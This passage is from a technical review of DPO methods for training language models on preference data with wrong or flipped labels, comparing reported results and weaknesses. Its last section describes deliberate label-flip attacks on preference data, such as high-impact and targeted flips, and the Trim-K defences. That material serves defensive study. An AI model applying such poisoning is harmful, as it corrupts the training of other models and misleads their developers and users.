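At flip rates below 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time, but at 50% training made it worse.

The theory of random flips predicts this steepening. Under the robust DPO error bound, the number of pairs needed to match the accuracy of clean data grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. That means about 6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 30%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. The bound applies to robust DPO with simple models, so it agrees with the experiments only qualitatively.

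They repeated the experiment with two other kinds of error. In one, the probability of each label depended on the gap in gold reward, so most errors fell on close pairs. In the other, the labels came from the gold scores with random noise added. At equal error rates, all three kinds did similar harm. This is surprising if errors on close pairs matter less than errors on clear ones, but win rate is a coarse measure because it counts how often the trained model wins, not by how much.

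Raising β, one of the remedies they tried, generally didn't reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it on summaries. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly lowered quality. With many labels on similar pairs, conservative DPO acts partly like a larger β, so these results give some reason to doubt that it would help against random flips. They don't settle the matter, because conservative DPO also sets a finite target on a single label, which ordinary DPO doesn't do at any value of β.

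Filtering the data worked better, but not against random flips. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs for which the gold model was confident about the better response. At a threshold of 0.8, this removed more than half of the data and still improved the results for the two kinds of error that depend on reward. With random flips, the share of wrong labels was the same before and after filtering, which means that the filter selected pairs only by the gold model's confidence and didn't use the recorded label. Comparing the gold model's choice with the recorded label would have found every flip, but nobody has a gold model for real preferences.

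### ROPO: giving disputed labels less weight

Liang and colleagues try to find flipped labels with the model in training. Their method, ROPO, combines a new loss with filtering and resampling. The loss is

(4α/(1 + α)²) · [L(z) + α·σ(−z)],

where L(z) is the DPO loss and α, which they set to 14, controls the added term. A pair's weight in the update is then

(4α/(1 + α)²) · σ(−z) · (1 + ασ(z)).

This weight peaks at 1 when z is slightly below zero and falls towards 0.25 as the model disagrees more strongly with a label. At z = −5 it is 0.27, about 11 times the weight of a pair at z = 5, compared with 148 times under DPO and about 8.5 times under robust DPO or the mixture-likelihood loss. The ROPO loss limits the influence of disputed labels almost as much as the corrections derived from a known error rate, but doesn't need that rate. Both of its terms keep falling as z grows, so no finite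 z minimizes the loss on a single label.

After each round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep their prompts in the dataset, it has the model write three new responses to each one, pairs these with the two original responses, and treats the original as better in each pair. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

Liang and colleagues prove that the added term separates flipped pairs from correct ones more easily than the DPO loss does. With 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, a model trained with DPO must be within 4 percentage points of its optimum before correct labels reliably have a lower loss than flipped ones, while a model trained with the added term only has to be within 50. For any given model, though, the DPO loss L(z) and the added term σ(−z) rank the pairs identically, because both fall as z rises, so a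 filter would drop the same pairs with either. The advantage must therefore come from how the loss changes the model during training. When Llama-2-7B was trained on Reddit summaries, flipped pairs made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth of pairs under ROPO and about 34% under DPO.

The main comparison covers two models and three datasets. For UltraFeedback Binarized and Alpaca Comparison, two sets of general requests, GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 prompts. For the third dataset, which contains summaries, GPT-4 compared the outputs with the dataset's chosen summaries on 500 posts. The table gives win rates in per cent with 40% of the labels flipped.

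| Model and data | DPO | IPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 82.7 | 82.9 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 49.6 | 45.2 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 54.0 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 54.5 |
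| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 35.2 | 51.6 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 79.2 |

Conservative DPO never beats DPO with Mistral. With Llama, it beats DPO in five of the six settings with flipped labels, counting the runs at 20%. The clearest gain is on summaries, at 7.8 points with a flip rate of 40% and 5.0 points with 20%. The standard error of these differences is about 3 points. DPO did especially badly there, and IPO, which also has a finite target, did better than any method except ROPO. These summary results are the best evidence in these studies that a finite target can help when labels are wrong.

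Conservative DPO's low scores with Mistral on UltraFeedback are harder to explain. Even without added flips, it scored 76.3%, while DPO scored 90.6%. Liang and colleagues took that DPO score from Zephyr-7B-β, a published model, so the two aren't directly comparable. But that doesn't explain the gap at 20% flips, where they report 86.2% for DPO and 63.6% for conservative DPO.

Their printed formula for conservative DPO may be part of the problem. It gives weight ε to the recorded label and 1 − ε to the reversed label, which would train the model to prefer the rejected response. Their proof that the loss isn't noise-tolerant uses the same formula. The results suggest that the code was correct. A model trained on the inverted loss should score better as more labels are flipped, because the flips partly undo the inversion, but conservative DPO's score was lower with 40% of labels flipped than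 with none in five of the six series. Still, doubt about the formula makes these scores weaker evidence than the rest of the table.

ROPO's advantage is largest on summaries, where it leads DPO by 16 points with Mistral before any labels are flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are noisy. The lead could also come from the resampled pairs, which teach the model that the dataset's summaries are better than its own. The judge compares the model's outputs with the dataset's summaries, so this training could raise the score. With Llama, ROPO scores between 78% and 79% whether 0, 20 or 40% of labels are flipped, so the model may be learning much from something other than the recorded preferences.

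The paper tests the parts of its method separately only with Mistral on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding resampling lowered it to 87.7%. In these figures the loss contributes twice as much as filtering, whose gain is within sampling error, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part.

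### Several passes with and without flips

Liang and colleagues also report win rates for DPO and ROPO on summaries after each pass through the data. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% after the first pass to 48.6% after the third with Mistral, and from 42.4% to 39.2% with Llama. Without added flips, its win rate with Llama rose from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second passes. With 20% of labels flipped, ROPO's win rate rose between the first and third passes, from 68.8% to 77.8% with Mistral and from 58.4% to 78.0% with Llama.

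These results come closest to showing that wrong labels cause a late decline. DPO got worse with repetition when labels were flipped and better when they weren't, as one would expect if the model first learned the general pattern and then memorised the errors. The decline is about as large as the sampling error with Llama, but more than twice as large with Mistral.

The loss distributions offer only weak support for the same explanation. The gap between the losses on flipped and correct pairs narrowed as DPO training went on, as it would if the model were fitting the wrong labels. But the researchers measured the losses after the first pass against the original reference model and those after the second against the model from the first. Changing the reference resets every margin to zero, so the gap would have shrunk even without memorisation.

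Drift could also explain the decline. The flipped labels may have moved the model further from the reference, or in a worse direction, but the paper doesn't report KL divergence or accuracy on clean test pairs, which would help test this. The results for each pass don't include conservative DPO, so they don't show whether it would prevent the decline.

### Weights learned during training

The July 2026 study by Qu and colleagues gives each pair its own weight to correct the shift that flipped labels cause in the DPO optimum, such as the fall from 0.90 to 0.82 described earlier. To recover 0.90, labels that favour the better response need about twice the weight of labels against it. In general, the ratio of the first weight to the second should equal the clean odds divided by the noisy odds.

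The clean odds are unknown, so the researchers train a small network to set the weights. For each pair, it receives the scaled margin z and the sum of the two scaled log-ratios. To train the network without trusted labels, they translate a prompt into Chinese and back, then adjust the weights so that the updated model prefers the same response for both versions. Only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident count towards this test.

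They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. GPT-5.1 then compared each method's outputs with DPO's on 800 prompts. The table gives the win-score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a method scoring below 1 did worse than DPO. Dr. DPO is another variant designed for noisy data. "Fixed weights" means that each pair's weight is σ(z) and depends only on z.

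| Method | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 30% | Summaries, 40% | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 30% | Dialogue, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weights | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
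| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Conservative DPO lost to DPO in all six settings. Its raw win rates, between 11% and 19%, exaggerate the gap because the judge declared many ties. On summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, it won 14% of comparisons, lost 36% and tied the other 50%.

A single pass with LoRA is also unlikely to show the benefit of a finite target, because the model is trained on each pair only once and has limited capacity to memorise it. As in the film reviews, the methods that allow larger margins did better, with robust DPO ahead of DPO, and DPO ahead of both finite-target losses.

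The fixed weights nearly match the learned ones in several settings. Multiplying a pair's loss by σ(z), with that weight held constant during the update, gives the pair an effective weight of σ(z)σ(−z), which equals the slope of the term that Liang and colleagues add to the DPO loss. Two groups thus found a benefit from reducing a pair's influence when the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Conservative DPO instead increases the relative influence of such pairs, as the earlier comparison of gradient weights showed.

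The learned weights are much less useful when labels are very noisy. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the mean weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the means were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two.

### Baselines and training length

All the conservative DPO scores in these experiments come from researchers who were proposing another method, and authors usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Chowdhury and colleagues gave conservative DPO an ε chosen for robust DPO. Liang and colleagues tuned it more fairly, searching for the best ε on each dataset at each flip rate, but they chose β on data without added flips and used the same value for every method on a task. Because β and ε together set the target margin, searching over ε alone can miss a good combination.

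Two groups with no stake in robust DPO's success compared it with DPO. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it beat DPO in none of the six settings without added flips, three of the six with 20% added flips and all six with 40%. It also beat DPO in all six of Qu and colleagues' settings. A method can therefore do well as a competitor's baseline, so neglect alone does not explain conservative DPO's poor scores. More likely, smoothing shrinks preferences that flips have already shrunk, which lowers quality in short runs where memorisation does little harm.

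The reported flip rates understate the noise, except in experiments where the true reward is known. If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are already wrong, flipping another 20% at random leaves 35% wrong, and flipping 40% leaves 45% wrong. A method that sets ε to the added flip rate therefore assumes too little noise, though searching over ε may compensate.

None of the four studies reports a sweep of ε for conservative DPO over several passes or plots its quality against KL divergence. Liang and colleagues searched over ε but give only the best score, and the sweep by Chowdhury and colleagues used robust DPO. In these experiments, conservative DPO often learned less than DPO from one or two passes over the same noisy data. The studies did not test whether conservative DPO holds its quality for longer once DPO begins to decline.

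## Whether annotator error has a fixed rate

Conservative DPO, robust DPO and the mixture-likelihood loss usually apply one error rate, ε, to every pair. This assumption holds by design when researchers flip labels at random. Real annotators may err more often on long answers than on short ones, and they can disagree without anyone making a mistake.

### What disagreement figures measure

Papers on noisy preferences often cite error rates of 20–40%, but researchers usually measure disagreement. In the human study for the original DPO paper, people agreed with one another on 65% of comparisons. Two annotators who err independently at rate ε disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 35% disagreement implies an error rate of about 23% if every pair had a clear right answer. If some pairs were close calls, ε would be lower, possibly zero.

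*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with the scores of a separate reward model and found that they disagreed on 22.9% of pairs. If the reward model errs on 10% of pairs, independently of the labels, the label error rate is about 16%. If the labels and the reward model favour the same kind of bad answer, the disagreement understates the error.

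Cho and colleagues also give counts for MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. Annotators were unanimous on 42% of the 10,461 pairs, split on 46% and mostly called a tie on 12%. A dataset with one label per pair would record all of these as a win for one response.

Showing that the error rate differs between pairs is harder. The study of HH-RLHF with ten reward models found wrong labels concentrated in some groups of pairs, but it used the recorded labels to sort the pairs. Sorting this way would separate wrong labels from right ones even if the errors were completely random. A fair test would sort pairs by something that doesn't depend on the label, such as length, and have experts check a sample from each group.

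### Five causes of an unexpected label

| Cause | What more annotators would show | Does a symmetric flip describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip, such as a misreading | The better response still wins most votes | Yes, if slips are equally likely on every pair |
| Near-tie | Votes close to an even split | No, Bradley-Terry already allows for it |
| Difference of taste | A stable split between groups | No, nobody has erred |
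| Shared bias, such as a liking for length | Agreement on the worse response | No, the errors all point the same way |
| Tampering | The untampered preference, if the new votes are honest | No, the attacker chooses the pairs |

A symmetric flip describes only the first cause, and treating the others as slips can distort the learned preference. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. With many labels, ordinary DPO learns a probability of 0.70 that short answers are preferred. Robust DPO with ε = 0.3 would treat the minority's votes as errors and push that probability to 1. Conservative DPO with the same ε would settle at 0.58, which understates the real majority.

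Shared bias produces little disagreement among annotators. If every annotator prefers the longer of two answers, the labels look clean, and no value of ε reveals the mistake.

### Why single labels don't reveal ε

Suppose 82% of a large group of annotators choose the same response. They might all be accurate and truly prefer it 82% of the time. They might prefer it 90% of the time and err 10% of the time, or always prefer it and err 18% of the time. More votes on this pair would make the 82% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

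If annotators flip labels at a constant rate ε, the minority's share of the votes on any pair is at least ε, so an obvious pair with 99% agreement implies that ε is at most 1%. But annotators probably make the fewest careless errors on obvious pairs, so the rate measured there may be too low for the rest of the dataset.

With one label per pair, a method has to pool evidence from similar pairs through the model. Fitting ε and the model together by maximum likelihood causes problems early and late in training. At the start, σ(z) is one half on every pair, so each label has a probability of one half whatever ε is, and the labels can't be used to estimate it. If the model later memorises every label, the mixture-likelihood loss is −log(1 − ε), which is lowest at ε = 0. The estimate of ε would therefore approach zero as the model memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones.

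Held-out labels avoid this problem because the model can't memorise them. But they can't be used to distinguish accidental errors from labels on nearly equal responses unless the model estimates the reward gaps correctly.

RE-PO, one of the baselines in *PLC-DPO*, weights the recorded and reversed orders of each pair by their estimated probability of being correct. Like expectation-maximisation, it alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting the model. Its win rate against DPO averaged 49.2% across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, so it brought no overall gain.

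### What a wrong ε does

The next table shows the effect of assuming different error rates when the true rate is 20%. The first result column gives the margin that conservative DPO sets for a pair with one label, at β = 0.1. The next two columns show where σ(z) settles with many labels when the clean preference is 80%. The last column gives robust DPO's net push from ten similar pairs, eight with correct labels and two with reversed ones, when the right answer is certain and the model already gives it a probability of 99.3%.

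| Assumed ε | Conservative DPO, target h | Conservative DPO, σ(z) | Robust DPO, σ(z) | Robust DPO, net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.68 | −1.93 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 | −1.18 |
| 0.2 | 13.9 | 0.61 | 0.80 | +0.07 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 0.57 | 0.95 | +2.57 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.54 | no limit | +10.07 |

In conservative DPO, a higher ε narrows the margins on single labels but moves σ(z) further from 0.80.

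In robust DPO, overestimating the error rate is much worse than underestimating it, which leaves the correction incomplete. At an assumed rate of 30%, an 80% preference becomes 95%, and the ten confident pairs push the margin up about 38 times as hard as they should. At 40%, even the 80% preference has no finite margin. A developer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore choose a low ε for robust DPO. This may be one reason 0.1 worked best for Chowdhury and colleagues on HH-RLHF.

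An accurate average error rate isn't enough if the rate varies between pairs. If annotators err on 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the average is 20%. With ε = 0.2, and assuming the clean preferences are certain, robust DPO would overcorrect the easy pairs, pushing their margins up without limit, and undercorrect the hard ones, settling at a preference probability of 0.75.

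### Soft labels and the worst case

Two methods from 2024, Huang and colleagues' smoothing rule and the geometric averaging of soft labels, replaced the single error rate ε with a separate value for each pair. Both need a good estimate of each pair's preference probability.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, allow for errors in that estimate. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂. The true probability p may be any value that satisfies

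(p − q)² ≤ ρ·q(1 − q),

where ρ sets how far to distrust the estimate. Training uses whichever p in this range gives the current model the highest loss. The loss is a straight line in p, so the worst value is always at one end of the range. If the model favours y₁, it is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), and if the model favours y₂, it is q + √(ρq(1 − q)), with both kept between 0 and 1.

Reversing a label adds z to the loss, so away from those limits the method amounts to DPO on the soft label plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q))·|z|. With ρ = 0.1, a 90% preference settles at σ(z) = 0.805. A 60% preference settles at exactly 0.5, because the penalty is larger than the gain from fitting the preference, so the pair gives the model no training signal to change.

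The penalty vanishes when q is 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO on ordinary single labels. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first. With smoothing of 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the target is 0.805 when the model agrees with the label, the same as in conservative DPO with ε = 0.195. When the model contradicts the label, DPO-PRO trains towards 0.995, which gives the label more weight than conservative DPO does.

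They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, for one pass over UltraFeedback, using soft labels from a reward model. To add noise, they mixed each soft label with its reverse. The table shows how often the same reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen one. DrDPO, another robust variant, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

| Share reversed | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
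|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

The paper claims an advantage at every noise level, but both baselines did better at 30%. The gain at 60% is also less useful than it looks, because when more than half of the labels are reversed, the data favour the worse response on average, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

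In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls in a maternal health programme. The soft labels came from an AI judge that compared each pair of reward functions ten times. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO-PRO's win rate was 63.9% and DPO's was 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO's was 35.3% and DPO's was 55.0%. Noise shouldn't nearly double a method's win rate, so these figures may depend heavily on chance. Neither test included conservative or robust DPO.

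### A flip probability for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use features of each pair to estimate the chance that its label was flipped. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO, uses the mixture-likelihood loss with a separate ε for each pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implied rewards. These features don't depend on which response the annotator chose.

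For a pair at z = 0, the update weight is (1 − 2ε)/2, which is 0.3 at ε = 0.2, zero at ε = 0.5, and −0.3 at ε = 0.8. When the weight is negative, training reverses the label. Conservative and robust DPO never reverse the label at z = 0, because they assume ε is below one half.

Allowing ε above one half creates another ambiguity. If annotators truly prefer y₁ 90% of the time and flip 20% of labels, 74% of the labels favour y₁. The same is true if they prefer y₁ 10% of the time and flip 80% of labels. The labels fit both explanations equally well, so the method depends on starting near the right one. Xu and colleagues first train the flip model during a warm-up stage, using what the language model has learned early in training, and then alternate between updating the flip model and the language model.

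Their two theorems don't remove this dependence, because each assumes what the other part of the method is supposed to learn. The first shows that if the flip probabilities are correct, minimizing the loss gives the same best model as clean data would. The second shows that the flip model converges quickly if the language model already predicts the clean preferences correctly.

To test the method, they simulated errors that depend on the pair. A randomly initialised logistic model gave each pair a flip probability, and they reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the model to control how many were reversed. The table gives win rates against the starting model on 1,000 prompts after one pass. HH_Golden is a version of HH-RLHF with better chosen responses.

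| Model and data | Share flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-Aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 26.9% | 49.1% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
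| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 44.8% | 61.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

Conservative DPO does much better here than in most experiments with random flips. Across the twelve settings with flipped labels, which include the Pythia runs at 10% and 30%, it beat DPO in ten and tied in one. Robust DPO beat DPO in only five.

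The accuracy figures suggest why. On HH_Golden, DPO ordered 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% of clean test pairs correctly as the flipped share rose from 10% to 40%, close to the share of labels left intact. The simulation reversed every pair of a certain kind, so the model probably learned to prefer the worse response on that kind of pair, in the test data as well. Robust DPO relies on correctly labelled neighbours to cancel the errors, and such pairs have few. Limiting the size of the wrong margin then helps more than amplifying the signal, although conservative DPO was no more accurate than DPO on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped (82.5% against 83.5%).

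Flipping-Aware DPO was 98.1% accurate in that setting, but the test favored it because the flips came from a logistic model of pair features, the same kind of model the method fits. Giving the method only the length features made the task harder. Real annotator errors may not follow such a model.

### Clean, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues add a third possibility, that the two responses are too close for the label to mean much. Their method, PLC-DPO, gives each pair three weights that sum to one, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. It first standardises the scaled margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Call the result u. The three scores are

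- clean: a starting score plus u/τ₁,
- flip: a starting score minus u/τ₁,
- tie: a starting score minus |u|/τ₂,

and a softmax turns them into weights. The two temperatures, τ₁ and τ₂, set how sharply the weights respond to the margin.

The clean weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, L(z), the flip weight multiplies the reversed loss, L(−z), and the tie weight multiplies a loss that is lowest at z = 0. Setting the slope of the corrected loss to zero gives its minimum. If the clean weight is above one half, σ(z) equals the clean weight at the minimum, so the corrected loss works like conservative DPO with a separate ε for each pair. If the flip weight is above one half, the target reverses. If neither weight is above one half, the target margin is zero.

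The method trains with ordinary DPO for about the first 7% of steps. It then mixes the corrected loss with the DPO loss, giving the correction more influence on pairs where one weight clearly dominates. It reuses probabilities that DPO already computes, so it takes no noticeable extra time.

Cho and colleagues trained three models for one pass over UltraFeedback, with no added label flips, and tested them on seven benchmarks. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 59.0%. Conservative DPO's averaged 46.1% and was below 50% in 18 of the 21 comparisons. This is weak evidence against conservative DPO, because the DPO run used as the reference seems to have done unusually well by chance. When they repeated DPO with three random seeds, its average win rate against that run was between 41% and 48%, depending on the benchmark.

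PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% over all 57 combinations. The runner-up, "rDPO", averaged 55.5%. The paper attributes that baseline to work on response length, so it may not be the robust DPO discussed here.

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO depends on how noisy the labels are. With Qwen2.5-7B on two cleaner datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO scored 50.0% and 50.9% against DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, it scored 72.3% and 69.5% against DPO trained on the same labels. ROPO, which filters suspicious pairs, scored 69.3% and 68.7%, so reversing labels, as PLC-DPO does, was only slightly better than filtering pairs. These noise tests didn't include conservative DPO.

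Evidence for the tie option is mixed. Replacing 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores increased PLC-DPO's lead over DPO from 8.3 to 18.5 points. But on MultiPref, the average tie weight rose only from 0.081 on unanimous pairs to 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Removing the tie option lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip option lowered it to 51.6%.

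### When the model judges its own labels

The main objection to these methods is that they use the model's own preferences to decide which labels are correct. Suppose the model wrongly learns to prefer long answers early in training. A correct label for a short answer then looks flipped, and PLC-DPO trains the model to prefer the long answer even more. On the next pass, the label looks even more likely to be wrong. Conservative DPO can't enter this loop, because a label that contradicts the model's preference always pulls the margin back towards the labelled answer. Under the mixture-likelihood loss, such a label has less influence but still pushes the margin in the same direction unless its ε exceeds one half.

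PLC-DPO's weights determine how independent of the labels it can become. If the clean and flip scores started equal and the average margin were zero, reversing a recorded label would leave the corrected loss unchanged, because the weights would swap too. The label would then influence training only through the ordinary DPO loss in the mixture.

Cho and colleagues reply that this DPO loss, the warm-up stage and the confidence rule keep early mistakes from dominating training. The correction had an average influence of 0.286 over the whole run and 0.026 in the first fifth, so ordinary DPO still had most of the influence. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% on data with 20% flips raised the average score from 71.0% to 73.6%. Removing the warm-up and the confidence rule lowered the four-benchmark average to 48.9%, below ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues also found that results depended heavily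 on the start of training. With 20% of HH_Golden labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with a warm-up and 77–85% without one.

The weights can be inaccurate even after a good start. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on unflipped pairs. Because unflipped pairs are four times as common, they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of them had natural errors, but probably not most. As further evidence for the weights, Cho and colleagues show that high flip weights tend to occur where a separate reward model disagrees with the label. However, two models can share a bias, so their agreement can't rule out a common mistake. Cho and colleagues also used that reward model to score most of their benchmarks.

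The best evidence on late training comes from checkpoints on HH-RLHF, where every method eventually got worse but PLC-DPO did so later. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on prompts like those in the dataset was still 87.8%, while the baselines had fallen to between 62.0% and 73.8%. Cho and colleagues attribute the decline to the dataset's responses, which are worse than what the starting model already writes. If so, perfect labels wouldn't prevent it, because a correct label only identifies the better of two poor responses.

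### Labels reversed on purpose

An attacker doesn't flip labels at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't use the model's predictions, so it can't reinforce the model's mistakes. The paper studies log-linear policies, in which z changes linearly with the parameters. Reversing a label adds z to the loss, so it shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The length of that vector is β times the distance between the two responses' features, regardless of which response is labelled as preferred.

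A defender can compute, before training, how much damage flipping each pair's label could do. The Trim-K method removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method tries to identify which labels the attacker changed, so both also remove or downweight informative pairs with correct labels.

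The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit responses, with 30% of the labels flipped, and a policy with 384 parameters. The table shows the KL divergence from a policy trained with DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. The high-impact attack flips the pairs that shift the gradient most when reversed. The targeted attack chooses flips that together push DPO away from the reference policy in the opposite direction to clean training. The penalised version of DPO increases the loss when the parameters move away from the reference.

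| Method | Random flips | High-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO is the best method against random flips and the worst in the table against both attacks, even though it uses the exact share of flipped labels. At ε = 0.3, it multiplies the effect of the labels by 2.5. Random flips weaken the labels' combined signal by the same factor, so this correction restores it. A targeted attack changes the signal's direction, so the correction amplifies the attacker's signal.

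Trim-K works best when the attacker flips the same pairs that the defender trims. In the targeted attack, the trimmed pairs included only 42% of the flipped ones, and trimming alone did slightly worse than DPO. Overestimating K also has a downside, since removing 30% of the pairs from clean data moved the policy 0.018 away from ordinary DPO.

Yang and colleagues didn't test conservative DPO. At ε = 0.3 it multiplies the effect of the labels by 0.4, so it would protect against bad labels by learning less from every label. It would therefore probably behave like the penalised DPO, further from the clean policy under random flips and closer to it under a targeted attack.

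The guarantees hold for any number of training steps but, like the error bound for robust DPO, assume that the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting point. The experiment ran for 100,000 steps, but a policy with 384 parameters has little capacity to memorise 160,000 labels, so the experiment can't show how well the defence would work once a large model starts memorising them.
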